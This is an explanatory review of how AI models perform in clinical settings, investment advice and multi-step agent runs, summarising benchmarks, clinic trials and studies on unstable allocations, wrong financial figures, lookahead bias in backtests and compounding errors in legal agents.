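OpenAI's HealthBench grades open-ended answers with rubrics, which list what an answer should or should not contain. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, typically about 11 for each. Each criterion adds or subtracts points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). A rubric might add points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and subtract points for recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic.

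The original benchmark no longer separates the leading models well. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 conversations with clinicians and is deliberately difficult. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that the benchmark overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

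At the benchmark's launch in 2026, answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 when used in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the winning product, and physicians may not try to cover every point that a rubric rewards.

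*InclusionMed* (2026), a project independent of that launch, ran newer models on the same benchmark in the autumn. The table shows results for four of them, along with medians for the ten models that ranked highest across the project's five medical benchmarks.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Treatment planning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
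| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Median of the top ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 48.8 |

All ten models scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions, and higher on assessment and diagnosis than on treatment. A reader could therefore mistake a clear, well-written answer for a sound treatment plan.

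### What a rubric score means

A rubric can reveal an omission because it lists in advance what the answer should contain. On HealthBench, however, an answer can make up for one missing point with several others, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of answers are safe. If a rubric gave 10 points for sending a patient to an emergency department and 20 in total for explaining the condition, asking about medication and being clear, an answer that did everything except send the patient to hospital would earn two-thirds of the points. *ClinConsensus* instead uses a threshold, so an answer has to cover enough of the criteria to count.

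The weights are also open to dispute. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians assigned points without making clear why one item was worth more than another, and because the criteria are not formally linked to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes the scoring more consistent, but guidelines may not cover a patient with several illnesses at once.

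PhysicianBench has stricter grading and is closer to an agent's work. The model has to find information in a simulated patient record, place orders and document what it did, and it passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. In the *InclusionMed* tests, the ten leading models together failed 912 of about 6,700 checkpoints, or 14%. Clinical reasoning errors caused just over half of these failures. The rest included failures to carry out or document an action, which a test of written advice would not detect.

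### Why exam scores do not predict harm

A medical exam question usually supplies the relevant facts and asks for one answer, often from a short list. For example, it might describe a woman taking warfarin and ask which antibiotic interacts with it. A model could answer this correctly and still overlook the interaction when a doctor asks only how to treat her infection, because it then has to notice the problem without being told to look for it.

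Exams also count most mistakes equally. A model that confuses two rare syndromes loses the same mark as one that recommends sending home a patient with a failing lung, so two models with equal scores can differ greatly in the harm they might cause. Exams also rarely penalise incomplete advice, although omissions caused most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found.

Recent results support this. *InclusionMed* excluded three tests of medical knowledge, one of them built from exam questions, because the models' scores were too close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were both among the models checked, yet on the safety and ethics questions of HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0. These scores are not harm rates either, but they show a difference between the models that the exam-style tests no longer could.

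A model's score when working alone is also a poor guide to how well doctors will do with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial with GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

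### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool, AI Consult, during real patient visits. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, treat most of Penda's patients. AI Consult reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it found no concern, and yellow offers advice the clinician may open. Red shows a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision.

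This design is meant to catch omissions. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer describes hearing a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She says the tool helped her find a problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support tool, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in the visit records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

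Together, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. These rates seem very high next to the estimate Sánchez cites of about 5% for diagnostic errors in American outpatient care. The settings and the definitions of error differ, and the reviewers in Nairobi may have counted many minor faults. They also judged what clinicians had written down, so better record-keeping could account for some of the improvement.

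The patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Employees of Penda and of OpenAI, which made the model the tool used, carried out the study.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested the tool's effect on patients more rigorously. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of experts assessed the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

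Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no effect. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

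Most patients in both groups recovered, which left little room for improvement and made a small benefit hard to detect. Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly, so the tool might help more in clinics with weaker supervision. Decisions that are better on paper may also make no difference to a patient with a mild infection who would have recovered anyway.

In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to judge diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, and notes comprehensive, when clinicians had the tool than when they did not. The clinicians wrote these notes themselves with AI feedback, so the result does not measure how often a model that drafts notes invents or omits details. Such errors could seriously affect the advice of an agent that reads the notes later. For example, if a note omits that a patient takes warfarin, the agent has no way to detect an interaction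 with an antibiotic.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4% neutral, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewing alerts cannot reveal the dangerous cases in which the tool should have raised one but didn't. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The trial also tested GPT-4o, which is much older than current models.

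### A hospital assistant for patients

AI Consult advises clinicians, who can reject a bad suggestion. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, a different assistant directly answers patients' questions about surgery, such as which medicines to stop beforehand and which symptoms to expect afterwards. It bases its answers on educational material that the clinic has approved. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients between March and August 2026. Two physicians independently assessed each exchange.

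The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. It failed on 324 of the 1,208 questions it was supposed to handle, or 27%. The failures include incorrect or incomplete answers, missing information, not sending a patient for urgent help, and unnecessary emergency warnings. Some could be dangerous, but others would only inconvenience a patient, so the 27% doesn't measure how often patients would be harmed.

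*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models, including GPT-4o, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. The Mayo figure is higher at least partly because it also counts answers that were unhelpful but harmless. Unlike the clinical officers in Nairobi, a patient may have no medical training to help them notice what an incomplete answer leaves out.

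## Investment advice: unstable allocations and wrong figures

A lawyer can check a filing deadline against the statute, and physicians can often agree that a patient needed a test, but nobody can show in the same way that a client should have had 60% of her savings in stocks rather than 50%. Researchers therefore often test investment advice indirectly, for example by checking whether it changes when it should stay the same. The company figures behind a recommendation are easier to check, and models often get them wrong.

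### From a client's answers to an allocation

An allocation divides a client's money among types of investment. The main decision is usually what percentage to put in stocks, which tend to earn more than bonds or cash over long periods but can lose much of their value in a bad year. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the information an adviser might receive to make this decision. The client is 46, has a high school diploma, earns $43,000 a year and has $37,000 in savings, investments and retirement accounts. When asked about risk, the client chooses the statement about taking average risks for average returns.

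Robo-advisers, an older kind of automated service, set a client's allocation with a short questionnaire and a fixed rule. A language model has no such rule that a client or regulator could read, and it generates the percentage the same way it generates any other text.

Regulators require advice to be suitable, which means it must follow from the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. Willingness is an attitude that only the client can state. Capacity for risk is how much the client could afford to lose, which depends on factors such as age, income, wealth and when the client will need the money. Advice that considered only willingness would not suit someone who is happy to gamble on stocks but needs the money for a house next year.

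Later returns are a poor test of whether advice was suitable. Telling the house buyer to put everything into stocks is bad advice even if the market then rises by 20%. There is also no correct allocation to compare the advice with in advance. Ross and Lo (2026) point out in *One Size Fits None* that reasonable advisers disagree, because the best portfolio depends on contested assumptions about future returns and about how much a client dislikes risk.

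### Advice that rests on one answer

Ross and Lo argue that a good allocation should depend on more than one fact about the client. To test whether language models' allocations do, they invented 1,000 clients whose age, income and savings varied almost independently of one another. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then measured how much each fact affected the portfolios by training simple statistical models to predict them from the client profiles.

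For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. Ross and Lo measure this concentration by summing the squares of each fact's share of the weight. The score is 1 if one fact has all the weight and 1/k if k facts share it equally. GPT-4o's stock allocations scored 0.78, roughly what one fact with 88% of the weight would produce. The full GPT-5.4 model used a broader mix of facts.

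Web search made GPT-4o's cash allocations depend on more facts but its stock allocations depend on fewer. All three GPT-5.4 versions spread each client's money more widely when they searched, but they also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because the searches led them to the same popular products. Two other language models, used as judges, still preferred the full GPT-5.4 model's explanations after a search, including for their relevance to the client, so an explanation can seem more personal even when the portfolio is less tailored to the client.

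The percentages depend partly on the invented clients. Income might carry more weight, for example, if their incomes varied more. Stated willingness ought to matter a great deal, but relying on it so heavily is risky if people don't answer the question consistently.

The level of risk also depends on the model. Cho, Bae and Kim (*Investor risk profiles of large language models*, 2026) found that Llama tended towards low risk by default, while GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. All the models they tested adjusted when told about the client, but to different degrees.

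### The same person, asked twice

People often change their answer when they are asked about financial risk a second time. In the US Survey of Consumer Finances, the same person in each of 3,712 households chose one of four statements about financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. About 41% chose a different statement the second time. The financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some had probably changed their minds, but the average answer hardly changed. In a Swiss and German study with no crisis in between, 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points on a 0-to-10 scale after about six months.

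Bakshi and colleagues measured how such changes affect AI advice. In October 2026, they gave seven models the details of 800 households from the American survey. Each model saw every household twice, once with its 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 risk answer. Age, education, income, net worth and financial assets stayed at their 2007 values, so only the risk answer could differ. The models had to reply with the percentage to hold in stocks. For the first 200 households, they also repeated each prompt word for word to see how much the advice varied by chance.

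| Model | Average change in stock share, all households | Average change where the answer changed | Average change, same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

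The averages for all households include the majority who gave the same answer twice. For the client with $37,000, a 32-percentage-point change would move almost $12,000 into or out of stocks. Rewording the prompt or telling the models to act in the client's best interest made little difference. The Swiss and German answers moved the advice by 11 to 18 points.

Another test shows how closely the models' allocations follow the answer. The researchers described 100 households eleven times each, once for every answer from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any household, whatever the clients' age or wealth. Across the seven models, moving from 0 to 10 raised the average stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points. At 10, the models did take age into account, recommending 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

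Younger clients received less stable advice, with an average change of 20 points for those under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Poorer households also saw larger changes than richer ones, but most of that gap disappeared after adjustment for age, income and education.

### How much the advice should move

Some movement is reasonable, because a different answer may reflect a different attitude. Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory, a standard way of handling unreliable measurements, to estimate how much. They treat the client's answer x as a true attitude t plus random noise e:

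x = t + e

The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in answers (x) that comes from true attitudes (t), or var(t)/var(x). It is estimated from the correlation between the two interviews. Other facts about the client, such as age and income, also help to predict the answer. If m is the best prediction from those facts, R² = var(m)/var(x) is the share of the variation they explain.

The best estimate of the client's attitude starts at m and moves part of the way towards the answer:

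estimate = m + λ(x − m)

The difference x − m is the part of the answer that the facts did not predict. It contains some real attitude, t − m, and the noise e. The discount λ is the share of its variation that is real:

λ = var(t − m) / var(x − m)

A best prediction is uncorrelated with its own errors, so var(t − m) = var(t) − var(m), and var(x − m) = var(x) − var(m). Dividing everything by var(x) gives:

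λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the American survey, ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, so λ = 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33. Suppose the statements are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and a client's facts predict an answer of 2. If the client answers 3, the best estimate of their attitude is about 2.33. A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the estimate by only about a third of a level.

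This shows how much to discount the client's attitude, but not what stock share is correct. To turn the discount into a benchmark for advice, the researchers measured how each model responded to an attitude it could be sure of, by telling it that answers to the risk question were very reliable. Five models responded almost as strongly without that note, which suggests that they normally treat the answer as reliable. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5's response was 89% as strong as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as strong. Against this benchmark, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much.

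The crucial assumption, which Bakshi and colleagues could not verify, is that a model's response to the note shows how it would treat a known attitude. If a model ignored the note and kept discounting the answer, the calculation would discount it twice and exaggerate the problem. The calculation also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and facts, that advice changes linearly with the answer, and that the correlation between interviews measures reliability. If many people really did change their minds during the crisis, the true reliability is higher than that correlation. At ρ = 0.8, higher than any figure the researchers know of for a single question, six models' advice still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was statistically in line with it.

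The changes of 10 to 16 points don't depend on any of these assumptions. But they don't show that any client lost money or received unsuitable advice, because the study did not measure harm.

### Asking instead of guessing

Warning the models that answers to the risk question are unreliable reduced the changes for most of them, but it also pulled clients towards a generic middle allocation. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to put an average of 22% in stocks instead of 4%. That may be an improvement for clients who picked the wrong statement, but it overrides the decision of those who really want no risk, and there is no way to tell the two groups apart from a single answer.

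Bakshi and colleagues therefore tested a clarifying question on 200 households, using scripted client replies. The models saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away. When the models advised without asking about the difference, the new answer moved the stock share by an average of 33.5 points. The shift fell to 1.9 points when the question was asked and the client replied that they had picked the wrong statement. When the client instead said the change was deliberate, the models responded slightly more strongly than they had without the question. The warning about unreliable answers, by contrast, cut the response to a deliberate change by about half.

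These are probably the best results a clarifying question could achieve. The researchers supplied both the question and the client's clear replies, so the test doesn't show that a model would ask unprompted, or that a real client would know whether their attitude had changed. Financial advisers built on language models may often fail to ask, as the medical chatbots in CARE-Bench did. A service with returning clients could automatically compare each client's answers over time and ask whenever two differ.

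### Human advisers

People also differ in how they advise the same client. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which professional and lay advisers recommended how much various investors should put into risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. A newer study by the same researchers, cited by Bakshi and colleagues, found that a language model responded about three times as strongly as human advisers to a client's stated risk tolerance.

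Advice that changes less when a client's answers change is not necessarily better. Bakshi and colleagues note that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. An adviser who recommended 60% in stocks to everyone would never change their advice when a client changed an answer, because they wouldn't be tailoring it to the client.

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's College London, 2026) found that most of the models it tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, and in the worst case estimated, it could cost an investor £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. The human advisers' fees erased much of their advantage. Many people have no adviser at all, and *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025)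 describes human financial advice as costly, biased and skewed towards the wealthy.

### Following AI advice for a lifetime

A more relevant comparison for people without an adviser is between a model's advice and what they do on their own. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts about their finances, how much to spend and how to invest, and received 952 usable responses. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 until death or age 90. For each year of a simulated life, GPT-5.2 answered a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the simulated person's own figures inserted. A smaller model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then added random changes in pay, employment and markets before the next year's prompt.

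Many respondents would have done better by following the advice. A third of respondents owned no stocks, and more than 20% in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30 and eventually owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Stocks made up about 65% of portfolios on average, and the share declined after about age 45, consistent with standard economic theory.

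The advice also had consistent weaknesses. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 told them to cut spending by a similar proportion even when they had enough savings to cover the gap. It rarely told people to rebalance, which means buying or selling assets to restore the intended mix after prices change. If a rise in the market pushed someone's stock share from 60% to 70%, GPT-5.2 generally didn't recommend reducing it. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings. This is close to a popular rule of thumb but less than the economic model prescribed for almost everyone.

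The researchers summarised this caution by estimating how patient a person would have to be for the advice to make sense. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value of spending next year relative to spending now. It is normally below 1, but the advice implied 1.034, meaning that people would have to value next year's spending more than this year's. A prompt that listed all the person's circumstances lowered the implied discount factor to 0.99 and improved the advice after a job loss, but it did not lead to more rebalancing. With the ordinary prompts, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results to GPT-5.2.

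GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share of stocks to men than to women. To find out why, the researchers added statements such as "I am a man" at random to prompts that did not mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference in the recommended share of diversified stocks came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the model responding differently to the stated gender.

The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, but real clients may not (a later section covers how they respond). Its economic model is also a disputable standard because, for example, a retiree who withdraws less than it prescribes may want to leave money to their children.

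### Wrong figures from company filings

Professional investors also use agents to research individual companies, and a grader can check the answers. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on questions about public companies' filings. The agents can search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator.

One question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. Centene's medical costs in 2020 were $86.3 billion, or 86.2% of its $100.1 billion in premium revenue. The filing also includes a larger revenue figure that counts services. Dividing by that figure gives 83.1%, which would wrongly put the company as a whole below the 85% minimum. An agent that used the larger figure could therefore cite the filing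 accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Finance Agent v2 gives an answer no marks if it fails any check that the test's designers consider essential, and partial credit otherwise. Three language models grade the answers. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score, 65.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which led the medical results in the previous section, scored 53.5%. Vals AI also reports a stricter measure, the share of answers that passed every check, but gives the top score as 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another. It has since replaced the test with version 2.1.

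The best language model scored 84.8% on analysing earnings, but none scored above 34.5% on building financial models, which combine many figures and assumptions to estimate what a company is worth. An early mistake in a financial model can affect every later calculation.

Other tests have found weaknesses. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, 2026) tested models on 220 requests typical of investment research. Claude Fable 5, the best general model, scored 49.2%, and a system from Samaya AI, which built the test, scored 56.0%. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested whether agents could recognise news that might affect a company's value. The best agent matched all of the professional analysts' labels in 52.4% of cases. False alarms ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an investor using Sonnet would have much more irrelevant news to sort through.

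Two researchers at Spain's securities regulator recorded how such errors arise. From April 2025 to January 2026, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity each month to score the 35 companies in Spain's main stock index. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group. Others invented a closing price, combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price, or added debt in dollars to a company value in euros. (Agents can also read web pages that someone has manipulated, which the next section covers.)

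Some errors came later in the work. A model that had the right inputs calculated a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. Another flagged its figure for a company's profitability as wrong, then continued to use it. One gave every bank the same default score. Because the explanations were fluent, readers could easily miss these mistakes. The models improved during the ten months, but all four types of problem the researchers identified remained at the end. The researchers did not report how often the errors occurred.

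### Why backtests flatter language models

Developers often support an investment strategy with a backtest, which applies it to past data to see what it would have earned. To test an ordinary formula on 2020, they can withhold any data from after each trading day. This is harder with a language model trained in 2024, which may have read about what happened next and so appear to predict events that it remembers.

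On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model with training data up to December 2023, whether the shares rose or fell on 29 July. They gave it only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". In a backtest that included the loan announcement, the same answer would have looked like a skilled forecast, even though the model could produce it without the announcement.

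The researchers turned this question into a general test. For each company and date, the model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they add the probabilities of "up" and "down". A total near 1 means the model answers "up" or "down", and a total near 0 means it recalls nothing. The average total was well above zero for the years covered by the training data, then fell almost to zero immediately afterwards.

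Gao and colleagues then checked whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were better when its recall was stronger. During the years in its training data, a forecast one step more favourable predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised that figure by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The effect of recall disappeared in 2024, after the training data ended. They conclude that memory accounts for some of the apparent skill, but they don't conclude that the forecasts are worthless. They also cite earlier work in which hiding company names and telling models to ignore later events failed to prevent recall.

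A more direct solution is to train a model only on text from before the test period. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with versions that had seen later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, from 3.20 to 3.65 in one pair and from 0.86 to 1.46 in another. Training a new model is expensive, so Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose reducing the influence of remembered outcomes while an existing model writes its answer. Across 11 models, the correlation between rankings on past data and rankings on data from after training rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Memory can therefore affect which model looks best, as well as how good its returns look.

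Many published tests of trading systems don't report basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that use language models. Only 50 reported keeping their development and test periods in chronological order, and 47 reported including trading costs. 48 reported accounting for companies that had dropped out of the market, whose absence can make past returns look better than they were. Even when the periods are in order, a system can benefit from what its underlying model read about the test period in training.

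A test in real time avoids this problem because the future prices don't exist yet. The Spanish researchers ran one alongside their study of reasoning errors. Each month, they simulated buying the five stocks a model scored highest and betting against the five it scored lowest. When they asked the model a simple question, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions on which figures to use and how to weigh them raised the average to 2.24%, and it reached 3.04% when people also reviewed the answers and had the models correct their mistakes.

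An advantage of 3% a month would be extraordinary if it lasted, but ten months is a short time to judge it. The models' accuracy in predicting which of the 35 companies would beat the index hardly changed, from 55% with the simple question to 58% with detailed instructions and 57% after human review. The higher returns therefore depended heavily on the ten stocks chosen each month, and a few lucky picks among ten can make a large difference.

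## How one error spreads through a multi-step run

In the Spanish study of stock scores, one model took its figures from the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of Amadeus IT Group. An agent that makes this mistake can still calculate the profit margin correctly, compare it correctly with other companies' margins and rank the share accordingly. The ranking will be worthless because every step after the first relies on the wrong company's figures.

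An error can easily spread through an agent's run because in every round the model reads its own earlier notes alongside statutes, share prices and the user's question. In a later round, a figure the agent guessed in its plan looks the same as one it copied from a statute, unless the text shows where each came from.

### How an error becomes a premise

A wrong search result can distort later searches. Suppose the agent in the county hospital example had taken "three years" from the 2016 ruling and then searched for "three-year limitation period medical negligence" to confirm it. That query favours other old rulings, and several of them will give the same figure. The agent now seems to have confirmation from several sources, but it found them by searching for the wrong figure.

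A tool can work correctly and still return a wrong result if the agent gives it the wrong input. If an agent enters a patient's weight as 154, in pounds, into a dose calculator that expects kilograms, the calculator returns a dose 2.2 times too high. Later steps receive only the dose, so the agent may correctly look up how often to give the drug and still recommend the wrong amount.

Some agents also save notes for later runs. If a client picks the wrong statement and an investment agent records that she accepts high risk, the note will influence her later portfolios.

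Assumptions are harder to trace because they don't come from a document. An agent that recommends an antibiotic for a 30-year-old woman may assume that she isn't pregnant. It then finds a drug, a dose and a length of treatment, with a sound source for each, and checking those sources would not reveal the assumption.

### The chance of a clean run

A simple model shows why small error rates matter in long runs. Suppose a run has n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened in the others. The probability that all of them succeed is:

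pⁿ

If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. It would therefore make at least one error in nearly one run in five.

Now add a check after every step that catches 80% of errors and lets the agent correct them. The error rate per step falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so p rises to 0.996. The probability of a clean run becomes 0.996¹⁰, or about 0.96. The check matters more as runs get longer:

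| Steps | Clean runs without a check | Clean runs with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 30 | 55% | 89% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |

Thirty steps is a realistic length, close to the number of tool calls that Claude Opus 4.8 made per question on Legal Research Bench.

A single check at the end of a ten-step run would, in theory, do almost as well. If it caught 80% of the faulty runs, about 96% of all runs (1 − 0.2 × 0.18) would be either clean or flagged. But a flag on the finished answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so someone still has to find that step before correcting the run.

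### Why real errors do not follow the formula

The formula treats errors as independent, but in practice they often have a common cause, such as a difficult question or an early misreading. For the same average error rate, more runs are then error-free. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs and the other 98% have none, compared with 82% if errors are independent. Those faulty runs are wrong at every step, so they contain no correct step that could contradict the mistake.

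A check is also less reliable when it shares a source of error with the work it reviews. A model that misinterprets a rule may misinterpret it the same way when it reviews its own work. A check that catches 80% of careless slips could catch far fewer of these errors.

The formula also assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong, but an agent can recover from one. It might write down the wrong year for a statute, then read the statute and correct its note. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish errors that the agent later corrects from errors that lead to failure. Other errors are never corrected but don't affect the answer. So pⁿ estimates the chance of a run without errors, which can be much lower than the chance of a right answer.

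### Legal runs examined step by step

The difference is large in *LexAgentHallu*, a test of legal agents by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They collected 3,414 questions on Chinese law from existing benchmarks and recent national judicial exams, then tested 18 systems, including agents built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifteen of the systems used the same tools, which let them search for statutes and similar cases, look up the text of an article or search the web.

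To score a run, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft a checklist from the verified answer, and legal experts then corrected the draft. The checklists cover 19 types of legal error, such as inventing a statute, giving the wrong deadline or leaving out an exception that decides the case. Eight further types concern the agent's process, such as calling the wrong tool, misreading what a tool returned or settling on a conclusion too early. A language model acting as judge read the whole run, including the intermediate reasoning and tool results, decided whether each error was present and marked the passage responsible. It used a separate prompt for each of seven families of errors so that it never had to look for everything at once.

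The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, had at least one hallucination in 89.0% of its runs. The worst system did in 98.7%. Zhou and colleagues use "hallucination" for every error on their list, including omissions and faulty logic, so these figures aren't comparable with the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues measured for Lexis and Westlaw. A run with one small error also counts the same as a run with many. On average, the best system's runs contained 28% of the legal error types that could have occurred.

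Many of these runs still ended in the right answer. Among correct answers to closed questions, which have a fixed answer, an average of 68% came from runs with at least one substantive legal error, with little variation across systems (61% to 78%). Process errors affected 37% of the correct answers on average, but the share ranged from 7% to 85% across systems, which suggests that better design can prevent many of them. A benchmark that scores only final answers would miss both kinds of error. These errors matter to a lawyer who reuses the reasoning, because an argument built on a misstated rule may fail in the next case.

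To select hard questions, the researchers gave each closed question to six models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. The 89% is therefore not an estimate for everyday legal work. The selection may also raise the 68%, because a correct choice on a question that the models got wrong 24 times is more likely to be a lucky guess. The researchers filtered the open-ended questions, 45% of the total, by quality instead.

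The judge is another source of uncertainty. It agreed with legal experts on 86.9% of decisions, while the experts agreed with one another on 95.1%. The 86.9% figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors, and false alarms would compound just as an agent's errors do. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of items, independently of one another, a run with 19 items and no errors would have a 62% chance of at least one flag. The true share of runs with an error could therefore be well below 89%.

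Zhou and colleagues also measured how often two types of error appear in the same run. For types s and t, they calculate:

lift = P(s and t) / (P(s) × P(t))

Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal occurred together almost three times as often as they would if the errors were independent (a lift of 2.82). Confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up legal doctrines occurred together about seven times as often (a lift of 7.07). The researchers conclude that such errors share a cause, which is plausible, since a wrong date for one stage of a case can make the next stage wrong too.

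But lift can also be high because some questions allow errors that others don't. If two errors are possible only in the third of questions that concern court procedure, and are independent within that third, their lift across all questions is 3, even though neither affects the other. The figures are still evidence against applying pⁿ to a mixed set of questions, because some questions offer far more chances to fail than others.

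### False details in a patient's record
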